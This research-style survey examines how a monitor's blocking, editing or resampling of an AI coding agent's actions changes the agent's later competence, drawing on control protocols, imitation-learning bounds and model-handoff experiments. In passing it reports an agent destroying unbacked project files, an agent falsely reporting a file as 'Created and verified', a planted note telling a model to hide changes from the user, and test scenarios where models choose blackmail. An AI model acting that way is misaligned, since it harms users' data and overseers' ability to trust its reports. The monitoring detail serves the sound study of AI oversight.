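# How blocking, editing or resampling an AI agent's actions affects its later competence

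## What a monitor can do to an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and reads the result before choosing again. Some actions do irreversible damage, so developers often add a monitor, which is a program, a second model or a person that checks proposed actions before they happen and can stop or change them. Stopping an action prevents any harm it would have done, but it also changes the record of work that the agent continues from, and the agent may do the rest of the task less well as a result.

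The loss of competence matters most for AI control protocols, which are oversight schemes meant to work even if the agent is not well-meaning. Designers judge a protocol by how much harm it prevents and how much useful work the agent still gets done, since never running the agent would be perfectly safe. An intervention that makes the agent less competent reduces that useful work, even when the monitor raised a false alarm.

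### The agent loop

The software around the model is its harness. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which is about robots, describes a loop that coding agents also use. On each turn, the harness gathers the text the model will read, the model picks an action, and the harness carries it out and appends the result. A reply with no action ends the task.

The model only writes text. At each step it produces the name of a tool with concrete arguments, which *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) calls a "tool proposal". Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The harness carries out every action, so it is the natural place for a monitor.

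The history, *h*, is the text that the agent reads before a step, and the world state, *w*, is the state of everything outside that text, such as files, databases and sent messages. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given *h*, and the agent draws an action *a* from that policy. The harness runs *a*, which changes *w* and returns a result *o*, and the next history is *h* followed by *a* and *o*. Without interference, the action that the agent chose, the action that ran and the action on record are all the same, but a monitor can make them differ.

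An agent's history can also stop matching the state of the world without a monitor, because other people and programs change files too. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) guards against this by refusing to overwrite a file that the agent has not read in the current session, and by comparing fingerprints of the file's contents to detect outside changes. It also classifies every action that touches the workspace as allow, ask or deny, a kind of monitoring that is common outside control research.

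### One deletion, five interventions

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent concludes that stale files are the cause and proposes `rm -rf build`, which deletes the `build` directory and its contents without asking for confirmation. The directory also holds the only copy of `notes.md`, a file the user wrote. Anthropic's reference for hooks (small checks that users attach to its coding agent, Claude Code) uses almost the same command as its worked example of an action to block. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, includes a case in which an agent deleted the original files after a command to move them failed, losing five project directories that had no backup.

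A monitor has five things it can do with the proposal.

| Intervention | What runs | What the history then contains | Do history and world state agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause: hold the action during a check, then run it unchanged | `rm -rf build`, a little later | The command and its usual result | Yes: the directory is gone, and so are the notes |
| Defer: pass the decision, or the step itself, to a person or another system | Whatever that person chooses; here she moves the notes elsewhere and deletes the rest | The agent's command, then her account of what she did | Yes, if her account is accurate |
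| Block: refuse to run the action and tell the agent so | Nothing | The command and a refusal | Yes: the directory is still there |
| Edit: run a changed or substituted action | A command that deletes everything in `build` except `notes.md` | The original command and a normal-looking result | No, unless the harness adds a note |
| Resample: discard the action and have the same agent generate another from the same point | The new proposal; here, a listing of the directory | The new proposal and its result, with no trace of the old one | Yes: nothing has changed, and the agent can now see the notes |

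The pause in the table saved nothing because the check missed the notes. A pause only gives time for one of the other interventions. It also changes the agent's history the least. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a review feature in a library for building agents, shows that after an approval the model receives the tool's ordinary output with nothing added. But circumstances may change during the wait. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes requests for approval that can stay open indefinitely.

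For longer waits, Anthropic has an option called "defer". The run stops and the pending call stays in the transcript. When someone resumes the session, by default up to 30 days later, the same call comes up for a decision again. Approving it leaves the same history as a pause, and declining it leaves the same history as a block. Deferral leaves a different history only when somebody else performs the step. LangChain lets a reviewer answer in place of the tool, and the agent receives the answer as a successful result. LangChain therefore tells reviewers not to reject actions with side effects this way. For example, if a reviewer answered `rm -rf build` with "leave that for now", the transcript would record a successful deletion even though the directory was still there.

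Editing creates the largest mismatch between the agent's record and what actually happened, and Anthropic and LangChain handle it differently. Anthropic's guide describes approving a call "with changes", after which Claude "sees the result but isn't told you changed anything". Its sample code changes the path `/tmp` to `/tmp/sandbox` in every shell command but not in calls to other tools. An agent that wrote a file to `/tmp` through the shell and then tried to open it with the file-reading tool would not find it there. LangChain by default adds a note before the result to tell the agent that a human reviewer replaced the call, that the replacement was authorized, that the agent should not repeat the original, and what ran instead. Developers can turn the note off. Even with the note on, LangChain advises making only small edits, because a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach,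 run the tool several times or do something unexpected. Its documentation gives no measurements to support this advice.

A harness could also rewrite the record so that the edited command appears in the history as the agent's own proposal. The history would then match the world state, but it would attribute to the agent a command it never proposed. A note about the edit avoids this, but the agent has to take the note at face value. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* describes an incident in which a tool in Claude Code appended a false note that the user or an automatic formatter had changed some files, with an instruction not to mention this to the user. A helper agent flagged the note as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to steer a model.

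With resampling, the agent still writes everything on its record, but the monitor affects which of its proposals appear there. If the monitor rejects proposals until one passes, the agent in effect acts on its policy restricted to the actions that the monitor accepts, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. If the agent gave the deletion a probability of 95% and the monitor rejects it, the rest of the run follows from an action in the remaining 5%. The record also stays clean only if the monitor acts before anything runs. Some harnesses start harmless reads while the model is still writing, and Joshi lists the ways this can go wrong when the harness discards the reply. The model may be told that a read never ran when it did, or a command from the discarded reply may keep running under an identifier that the model never saw.

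### What a harness writes after a refusal

Joshi built a desktop harness called Crewroom, tested ten other harnesses by hand, and sorted the ways a tool call can end into thirteen classes, each with the text the model should receive. Nine of the classes cover calls that were stopped, cut short, or whose outcome was left uncertain.

| How the call ended | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| A limit on calls, time or spending stopped it | Word that it did not run, and an instruction to wrap up with what it has |
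| A hook or plug-in vetoed it | The text of the veto |
| The current permission mode forbids it | Word that permission was lacking, that other tools may work, and that the person decides |
| A built-in guard stopped it | What the guard protects, and what to do instead |
| A rule, a safety check or the person refused it | Who refused, and that it did not run |
| The approval request closed with no answer | That it did not run and nobody refused, so the agent may ask again |
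| Somebody interrupted the work | One fixed sentence about the interruption |
| The harness is retrying the reply that contained it | That the harness discarded the call for this reason |
| The harness crashed before recording a result | That the outcome is unknown, and to check before repeating |

The remaining four classes are calls that succeeded, calls that ran and failed, calls the harness could not interpret, and calls lost because a reply ended early. There is no class for calls that were altered before they ran.

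Several of these endings leave `build` as it was, yet they call for different next steps. An agent told that nobody answered can reasonably ask again, while one told that a guard protects the directory should look for another way to get a clean build. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the refusal of a delete command includes the user's suggestion to compress the files into an archive instead. Any experiment on blocking therefore tests a particular wording. Joshi holds that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds, and recommends naming whoever refused and stating that the action did not happen. Joshi did not measure how models respond, and leaves open whether they retry a refused action by writing the command differently.

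The text can also be false. In Crewroom's non-interactive mode, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a thirty-second command. In all three runs, the command was recorded as "aborted before completion" but ran to the end. In a single run, a command with a three-second time limit was reported as timed out but also finished. If the command had been `rm -rf build`, the agent would have continued with a history implying that the directory had probably survived, when it had been deleted. These are one developer's checks of one private program, with scripted replies instead of a real model, so they show how a history can become wrong but not what an agent would do with it.

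### Direct cost and side effect

When a run fails after an intervention, the failure may be a direct effect of the intervention or a side effect. It is a direct effect if the task needed the action. For example, if the build cannot succeed until `build` is empty, and the monitor will not allow anyone to empty it, no agent could finish. It is a side effect if the task was still possible (delete everything except the notes, then rebuild) but the agent repeated the refused command until its steps ran out, gave up, or made mistakes in files unrelated to the directory.

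Scores alone are not enough to tell the two apart. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a near miss in an experiment that ran command-line agents from four providers. Three finished their tasks at the first attempt, and the fourth used up its allowed attempts every time. The fourth agent's failures had nothing to do with how well it could write code, though they looked like evidence of a bad product. The experimenters had started it without permission to write files, so its harness automatically refused each write. The agent also treated its own scratch directory as its workspace. When asked to create a file, it made one there and reported "Created and verified", while the automatic check examined a different folder and found it unchanged.

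In principle, the two losses can be measured separately. Let *S(h, w)* be the chance that the agent completes the task from history *h* and world state *w*, with any prohibitions from the monitor still in force. The first value needed is *S* for the undisturbed run. The second is *S* for the world state after the intervention, but with a history that the agent produced by itself, say by listing `build`, noticing the notes and leaving the directory alone. The third is *S* for the actual history and world state after the intervention. The drop from the first value to the second is the direct loss, and the drop from the second to the third is the side effect. With invented values of 80%, 70% and 55%, the intervention lowers the chance of success by 25 percentage points, of which 10 are direct loss and 15 are side effect. The second value is hard to measure in practice because there may be many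 such histories, or none that the agent would ever write.

An intervention's side effect can help the agent. A refusal that mentions the notes gives the agent a fact it lacked, and a run that was heading for failure may recover. Trials therefore count both the failing runs that an intervention rescues (the recovery rate) and the succeeding runs that it spoils (the disruption rate).

### Three questions about the history

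Many researchers in this area suspect that agents do worse after an intervention because their history no longer looks like one they would have produced. This idea involves three separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

Interventions differ in whether they leave the agent with an off-distribution history, meaning one unlike those it meets in training or in its own undisturbed work. Text is on-policy if the agent could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Pausing an action leaves only on-policy text, but a command that a harness writes into the record under the agent's name may well be off-policy. Refusals are harder to classify, because the agent did not write them but may have read many if its training included a permission layer. A silent edit can look normal at first and odd later, when the agent lists its files and finds `notes.md`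 in a directory that its record shows as deleted.

To find out whether an agent does worse after a monitor intervenes, researchers have to compare those runs with undisturbed ones and subtract any drop in performance that the intervention causes directly.

When an agent with an unusual history does worse, the unfamiliar text may not be the cause. The agent may have fewer steps left. It may have correctly concluded that the user dislikes deletions, and become cautious about other deletions that the task needs. After a silent edit, it is working from false information, which would mislead any reader, even one who found every line familiar. To show that unfamiliarity caused the harm, an experimenter has to keep the world state, the remaining steps and the information in the history fixed, and change only whether the text is of a kind the agent would have written.

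## Why a changed history could make an agent worse

The main reason to expect harm from an unfamiliar history comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying recordings of an expert. In the simplest version, behavior cloning, the program learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat next-token prediction, the way language models are first trained, as a special case of behavior cloning.

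### How errors compound

A policy that copies an expert does best in situations the expert visited often. After a mistake, it may end up in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has little training and is more likely to make another mistake. This mismatch between training and use is usually called covariate shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how it compounds, with each deviation leading to less familiar situations and lower accuracy.

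Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this in two video games. They trained a program to steer a racing kart by copying a human driver, on a track the kart could fall off. More laps of human driving did not help, because the laps were all much alike and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The program that copied it often got stuck against one, where it had never seen the expert jump.

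Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert visits. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε.

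For *T* = 50 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can reach 25, half of the maximum of 50, even though the learner agrees with the expert 99% of the time. This worst case is possible because ε is an average over the steps, so all of the disagreement may fall on the first one. The learner then goes wrong on that step in half of its runs (50 × 0.01 = 0.5). If it never recovers, each of those runs has a cost of 50, and the average over all runs is 25. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example, by Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With the same *T* and ε, the formula for that example gives about 9.4 expected mistakes when the learner works from its own predictions, compared with 0.5 when it always sees the correct previous item.

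The outlook improves if ε describes the learner's accuracy in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that in this case

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε,

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5. When some mistakes are beyond repair, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is 25 again. To train such a learner, they proposed an algorithm called DAgger. It runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

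Later theory gives more favorable results for plain copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) rewrites the older limit as *RT*ε, up to a constant, where *R* is the range of the total score. Coding tasks usually end in a pass or a fail, so *R* is 1 and the limit grows in proportion to *T* instead of its square. In the example, the success rate could drop by about 50 percentage points. The paper also proves that the guarantee need not depend on the length of the task if training uses the logarithmic loss (the standard choice for language models) and the learner can represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can again grow with length when a model cannot represent what it is copying, as may happen when a small model imitates a large one.

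Coding agents also show the effect, though on a smaller scale than the worst case. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to imitate a larger one and tested them on 466 real software bugs. After plain imitation, the smaller model solved 22.9% of the bugs and the other solved 23.4%. After training with a version of DAgger, in which the teacher took some of the turns and labeled all of them, they solved 27.3% and 29.8%. The researchers also measured how far the smaller model's choices diverged from the teacher's in the smaller model's own runs. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then gradually rose to 0.126, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The gain of four to six points is only what DAgger recovered, so the full loss from covariate shift could be larger.

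### From the agent's mistakes to a monitor's interventions

These theorems are about how often the learner itself departs from the expert. A monitor can put an agent in an unfamiliar situation even when the agent has made no mistake, so the theorems apply only by analogy. The intervention takes the place of the first mistake, and the outcome of interest is the agent's error rate afterwards.

A small rise in the error rate per step would do serious damage. Suppose, for illustration, that each step carries a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task. An agent with 30 steps left then succeeds with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If an intervention raises the risk to 3% for all 30 steps, success falls to 40%. If the higher risk lasts only five steps, success is 67%. On this account, an early intervention does more damage than a late one, and the damage depends heavily on how soon the agent returns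 to familiar situations.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out that a coding agent's state includes its whole history as well as the codebase. The history normally only grows, so somebody can restore a deleted file, but a refusal or edit stays in the history. They also measured how far the histories of two models trained to copy Claude 3.7 Sonnet drifted from Claude's own. They generated 50 runs from each model on ten bugs and converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers that represents its content. The distance from Claude's histories dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept climbing. This distance measures how unfamiliar the histories became, but not whether the unfamiliarity did any harm.

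Most current agents have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which is usually on-policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish on-policy learning, in which the model improves on runs it has just generated, from off-policy learning, in which it learns from trajectories that somebody else supplies. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, write that a model trained on-policy learns to recover from its own mistakes rather than those of some other distribution. That should make an agent much steadier after its own errors, but not necessarily after a command that a monitor wrote, unless the monitor was also present in training.

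### A limit that holds for every intervention

However an agent reacts, a monitor cannot affect runs in which it never acts. Imagine the same agent doing the same task twice with the same random draws, once with a monitor and once without. The two runs are identical until the monitor first intervenes, and if it never does, they end the same way. Only runs with at least one intervention can turn out differently, so

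|success rate with the monitor − success rate without it| ≤ probability that the monitor acts at least once.

Ross and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an expert who takes over with probability β at each step, so the learner controls every step of the run with probability (1 − β)*ᵀ*. Applying this reasoning to the learner's mistakes instead of interventions also gives the pass-or-fail limit of *T*ε.

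Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, and it gives a realistic rate of false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if blocks are independent, an agent that takes 50 harmless actions has a probability of 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%, of at least one false alarm. False alarms can therefore change its success rate by at most about 18 percentage points. This limit applies to the direct effect and the side effect combined, since neither can occur before the monitor acts.

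Even if the actions are not independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 actions is at most 50 × 0.4%, or 20%, and it is lower if the alarms cluster in a few runs. Claude Code also lets many actions through without running the classifier, including file reads and edits inside the project. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a denial, whether justified or mistaken.

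The actual loss is usually well below the limit, because some of the affected runs would have failed anyway and others still succeed. Suppose the monitor touches 18% of runs, and 70% of those would have succeeded otherwise. If 20% of the runs that would have succeeded now fail (the disruption rate) and 10% of the runs that would have failed now succeed (the recovery rate), the overall success rate changes by 18% × (30% × 10% − 70% × 20%), a drop of about 2 percentage points. A trial that reports only overall success could easily miss a drop this small, even though one in five of the touched runs that would have succeeded now fails.

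The limit is of little use for long tasks, because at the same false-alarm rate a run of 500 actions has an 87% chance of at least one interruption. A less accurate monitor reaches that level in far fewer actions. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, a fast filter, flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and if nothing rechecked its verdicts it would interrupt about 99% of 50-action runs. The limit also fails if the monitor changes anything before it first intervenes, for example through a sentence in the agent's instructions about being monitored or through checks that use up the agent's time. Because the limit compares two runs of the same agent, it does not cover an agent whose training included the monitor.

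### From unusual history to erratic behavior

The imitation-learning theorems allow for a policy that does as badly as possible in situations unlike its training data, but they do not show that a language model will. A model might do better than this worst case because the history after an intervention may be less unusual than it looks, may contain useful information, or may be unusual but still good.

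Agents that learn by running real commands will have seen many errors in training. Some developers also deliberately keep failures in their training data. *LLM4Cov* (2026), a paper on agents that write test programs, cites a finding by Lan and colleagues that discarding unsuccessful runs leaves too many easy cases, and that including segments of failed runs improves the agent. A refusal often arrives in the same form as an error. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a denial comes back as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. A refusal may therefore be an ordinary event for an agent trained on failures.

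The reason given for a refusal can also improve the agent's next decision. Anthropic reports that a false alarm leads to a single retry, after which the agent "usually finds an alternative path", but gives no success rates for the interrupted tasks. If this is right, a block adds few steps and has little further effect. Without those rates, it is hard to rule out that some agents find an alternative path but do the rest of the work less well.

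Unusual text in the history does not necessarily make an agent worse. A monitor might replace a clumsy command with a better one that the agent would almost never have written. A measure of how improbable the history is would then rise, although the agent's chances of success had improved. Even a history that is both unfamiliar and poor need not stop a capable model from succeeding. In one run that Lauffer and colleagues describe, a weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. A stronger model then took over, with no indication that another model had written the earlier turns, and found and fixed the bug.

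There is some evidence on the other side. Liao and colleagues argue that a teacher model becomes a less reliable guide on histories far from its own. They call this the "prefix trap", where a prefix is the history up to a given step. Their training method has the student practice on the teacher's histories, mostly on the early steps. In mathematics, this worked better than training on the student's own histories when the gap between the two models was wide. In search tasks, where the teacher remained reliable on the student's histories, the two methods did equally well. This fits the idea that even strong models do worse on unfamiliar histories. But a weak student's history is also likely to contain wrong results and bad plans, which could mislead a teacher even if the style were familiar.

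### Rival explanations and what they predict

If agents do worse after an intervention, at least seven explanations are available. They make different predictions, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Direct cost: the task needed the action | An agent that reached the same world state by itself, under the same prohibition, does just as badly |
| Selection: the monitor steps in when a run is already going wrong | The gap closes when researchers compare each run with a copy left alone from the same point |
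| Lost steps: the intervention used up time or room in the history | Giving the steps and room back removes the loss, and the same amount of harmless delay causes an equal one |
| False information: the history no longer matches the world state | A truthful note removes the loss, however oddly worded, and a false record does damage even in the agent's own style |
| Justified caution: the agent has learned what the user or monitor objects to | It avoids actions like the refused one but does unrelated work as well as before, and stating the rule at the start has the same effect |
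| Bad examples: the agent carries on in the manner of the failures it reads | Its own failed actions do as much damage as anyone else's, and good work by another author does none |
| Unfamiliar text: the agent is off-distribution | Putting the same facts in text the agent would have written removes the loss, while good but improbable text still does damage, including to unrelated decisions |

Selection is the hardest of these to avoid in data from ordinary use. If the Gusto sessions with a denial failed more often than the rest, the cause might be that difficult tasks lead agents to try riskier commands. Researchers can avoid this problem by copying a run at the point of intervention and continuing it once with the intervention and once without it, or by intervening at random.

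The effects of bad examples and unfamiliar text are also hard to separate, because the text that monitors stop is often both bad and unfamiliar. The most informative cases involve text that is unfamiliar but good, such as a stronger model's correct action placed in a weaker agent's history, or familiar but bad, such as the agent's own failed command. If only the failed command makes the agent worse, monitor designers should worry less about who wrote the history and more about leaving failures in it.

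An agent that has practiced with refusals may cope better because they have become familiar, but it may also have learned what a refusal forbids and which alternatives usually work. Improvement after such training therefore does not show whether the agent originally did worse because the text was unfamiliar or because it was too cautious.

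## Continuing a history the agent did not write

When one model takes over a task from another, it inherits a history in which it wrote none of the actions. Several coding products let users switch models mid-task, so they can start with a cheap model and bring in a better one if the first gets stuck. A switch leaves the new model with far more actions it didn't write than a monitor does by editing one command. If continuing from another author's actions is harmful in itself, the harm should be easiest to see after a switch.

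### Switching models partway through a task

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested such switches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub, each with tests that check whether the agent has solved it. The study used a weaker and a stronger model from each of two companies. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. It tested switches in both directions, at seven points ranging from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the starting model's usual run length on tasks of similar difficulty.

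The receiving model always inherited the files as the outgoing model had left them. The researchers also gave it either the full history, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary it wrote itself, or no history. They did 58,000 runs in total, including runs in which each model worked alone. In the full-history condition, the researchers did not tell the receiving model about the switch, so the outgoing model's reasoning and commands appeared where the receiving model's own would normally be.

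The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switch points. It covers only tasks that were still unfinished when the switch was due, so the scores for models working alone differ between the two directions.

| Who worked, and what was passed on | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
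| Strong model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Switch, files and full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Switch, files and outgoing model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Switch, files and incoming model's summary | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Switch, files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

A strong model that inherited a weak model's full history recovered less than half of the gap between the two, 47% for Claude and 36% for GPT. When it inherited only the files, it recovered 64% for Claude and 84% for GPT. A strong model's history did help a weak model, however. Haiku solved 65.6% of the tasks when it continued from Opus's full history, compared with 60.9% with only Opus's files and 54.6% alone.

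These results roughly separate the direct loss from the side effect. Opus alone solved 79.2% of the tasks. Starting afresh from Haiku's half-finished files, it solved 72.4%, so the state of the files accounts for about 7 points of the loss. Its score fell another 3 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) when it also read Haiku's history. For GPT, the files account for 4 points and the history for 12 (9.2 to 15.4). The split is approximate because a model that starts afresh has a nearly empty history instead of one it wrote itself. It is also told that a previous agent worked on the task, while the model with the full history is not.

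Ganz and colleagues tested how much that sentence matters by adding a similar notice to the full history in the Claude runs. Opus's success rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, still short of the 72.1% it reached on the same tasks without the history. Most of the harm therefore remained even when the model was told that somebody else had done the earlier work.

On average, Luna had taken about 10 steps when Sol took over. Sol then took about 15 more if it had only the files, but about 7 if it also had the history. With the history, Sol may have accepted Luna's analysis and finished too soon, which would be poor judgment rather than erratic behavior. Opus took about 27 more steps in both conditions, so a shortened run cannot explain its smaller loss.

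### Authorship and quality change together

In this study, Opus continued either its own good histories or poorer ones by Haiku, and Haiku continued either its own poorer histories or better ones by Opus, so authorship and quality always changed together. Quality clearly matters, since switching to the other model's histories hurt Opus and helped Haiku. But unfamiliar authorship could also have lowered performance in both cases. Opus might have coped better with equally poor work in its own style, and Haiku might have gained more from equally good work in its own style. Testing this would require histories from another model that match the quality of the receiving model's own, which the study does not include.

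The researchers did find that a weak model's history can be almost harmless on other kinds of tasks. They gave the GPT models 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of long web searches. With the full history and no notice, the strong model recovered 95.8% of the gap and needed about three fewer steps than if it had started again. On chat tasks in which the user reveals the requirements one at a time, the strong Claude model recovered 86%. If unfamiliar authorship hurt performance on every task, the harm should have appeared here too. Sol can use a web page that Luna found as well as one it found itself, but a wrong theory about a bug can mislead any model that believes it.

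A few experiments come closer to the missing comparison. In one by the SWE-bench team (2025), an agent switched at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every step, so each model read a history that was about half the other's work. The mixture solved 39 of 50 tasks, compared with 32 for GPT-5 alone and 33 for Sonnet 4 alone. In a larger run with strict alternation, it solved 333 of 500, again more than either model alone. However, the two models may have caught each other's mistakes, which could hide any harm from reading unfamiliar text. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which each solved 32 of the 50 tasks alone, solved 31 together. With only 50 tasks, a difference of several could be luck, but a large drop in performance from mixed authorship would be hard to miss.

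In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in its work on coding tasks and had a fresh agent continue from its files, with or without its history. The history raised the success rate by 6.1 percentage points when the new agent was the same Qwen model, by 6.6 when it was a Gemma model and by 14.9 when it was a Devstral model. It also cut the median number of actions and results in the rest of the run by 57% to 59%. All three models received the history labelled as historical evidence that they should check, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model mistakes another's text for its own.

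### Chats and partial solutions

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, compared how a model continues another model's history with how it continues its own, a comparison the coding studies lack. One model wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, and a second model wrote the last. They compared the result with a conversation the second model had written throughout. They tested 72 pairs of models, drawn from nine, on each of two benchmarks: CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, and Multi-IF, which adds a new requirement to a piece of writing at each of three turns.

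On CoQA, 16 of the 72 switches made a statistically significant difference, and on Multi-IF, 18 did. In the published tables, 25 of these 34 effects were improvements. The changes on Multi-IF ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13, and most of the large gains occurred when a weak model continued a stronger model's work. Here too, the effect of the earlier work's quality is hard to separate from the effect of who wrote it, but some pairs of models were close enough in ability to do so.

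Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.786 and 0.784 out of 1 on CoQA when they continued their own conversations. When they continued another model's conversation, Gemini's score fell by 0.010 and Claude's rose by 0.007. DeepSeek-v3.2 provides the strongest evidence that unfamiliar turns can lower a model's score. Its score fell after all eight of the other models, by 0.02 on average, and by 0.025 after Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was slightly better than DeepSeek at the task. Qwen-2.5-72B did at least slightly better after every other model. Some models may therefore do slightly worse when they continue turns they didn't write, but these scores are for a single answer at the end of a chat. An agent with 30 steps left might do worse at many of them, or recover after a few.

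Mathematics provides similar evidence. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that all their models could solve, cut a model's reasoning off after 30%, disturbed the last part of it and had the same model or another one continue. A problem counted as solved if at least five of eight attempts reached the right answer. QwQ-32B solved 99.3% of the problems when it continued its own reasoning, and 98.4% and 97.1% when it continued that of two weaker models. R1-Llama-8B, one of the weaker models, solved 94.0% from its own reasoning and 93.8% from QwQ's. Continuing another model's reasoning therefore lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point in two of the three comparisons. The partial solutions were probably closer in quality than the coding histories were, since every original solution had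 reached the right answer.

Older and smaller models did not always do so well. In *Reasoning Relay* by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.8% of a set of mathematics problems alone. When it continued the opening of a solution by Gemma-3-4B, which solved 68.1% alone, it solved only 43.6%. With a longer piece of Gemma's solution, it solved 63.8%. Llama did even worse (42.2%) with an opening by Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from its own family, which counts against unfamiliar style as the explanation for the early loss. The experiment also never had Llama resume its own interrupted solution, so the interruption or the new prompt may have caused the loss.

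### The same content in another form

If an agent receives the same history in two different forms, the quality of that history cannot explain a difference in its results. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this setup with coding and command-line tasks. A weak model, Qwen3.8-27B, handed its work to one of three stronger models. The stronger model received the history either in its own conversation, as if it had done the work itself, or in a log file it could search. The stronger models solved more tasks with the log file in 10 of 12 comparisons, fewer in one and the same number in one. In the comparison with the largest gap, Kimi K3 solved 47.8% of the tasks with the history in its conversation and 62.0% with the log file. It solved 73.5% when it worked alone from the start.

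When the weak model, Qwen, took over from two of the three strong models, it did better with the history in its conversation than in a log file in seven of eight comparisons, and equally well in the other. Results were mixed for the third strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose full reasoning is hidden. This is evidence against the idea that another model's text does harm simply because it takes the place of the agent's own. A simpler explanation is that text in an agent's conversation influences it more than text in a file, so the quality of the earlier work matters more there. However, a model can skip most of the history when it is in a log file, so the two conditions also differ in how much the model reads.

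von Recum and colleagues changed the wording more directly. They had another model rewrite the reasoning so far, with the same content, and returned it to the model that had produced the original. Of the seven kinds of disturbance that they tried, including false statements and random characters, this one lowered accuracy most consistently, although accuracy usually remained high. It is the clearest sign in any of these studies that style alone can affect competence.

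The rewritten text had lost most of its expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". After the rewrite, only about 8% of a model's sentences expressed doubt, compared with about 15% normally. Seven of the nine models also shortened their reasoning, by between 22% and 62%. The models seem to have continued in the confident manner of the text they were given and checked their work less. This is closer to copying a bad example than to being disrupted by unfamiliar text, and it would not have happened if the rewriter had kept the doubts. A monitor that rewrites an agent's words therefore risks removing habits that the agent relies on to catch its mistakes.

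### Inserted sentences

A monitor usually changes one action in a history that is otherwise the agent's own. The closest experiments to this insert a sentence or short passage into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this in two invented scenarios, one where models often decide to blackmail somebody and one where they often decide to report wrongdoing. The inserted sentences were meant to discourage the decision, for example by expressing doubt or mentioning consequences.

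For the off-policy insertions, the researchers wrote sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy insertions, they resampled the model's next sentence many times at the insertion point and picked one with the desired meaning. The off-policy sentences had small and unstable effects on the final decision, mostly near zero. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases removed the blackmail or the reporting entirely.

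The researchers also checked whether each insertion changed the text immediately around it. The table shows how often it had no visible effect there.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect, blackmail | No effect, reporting wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Same model, resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% |

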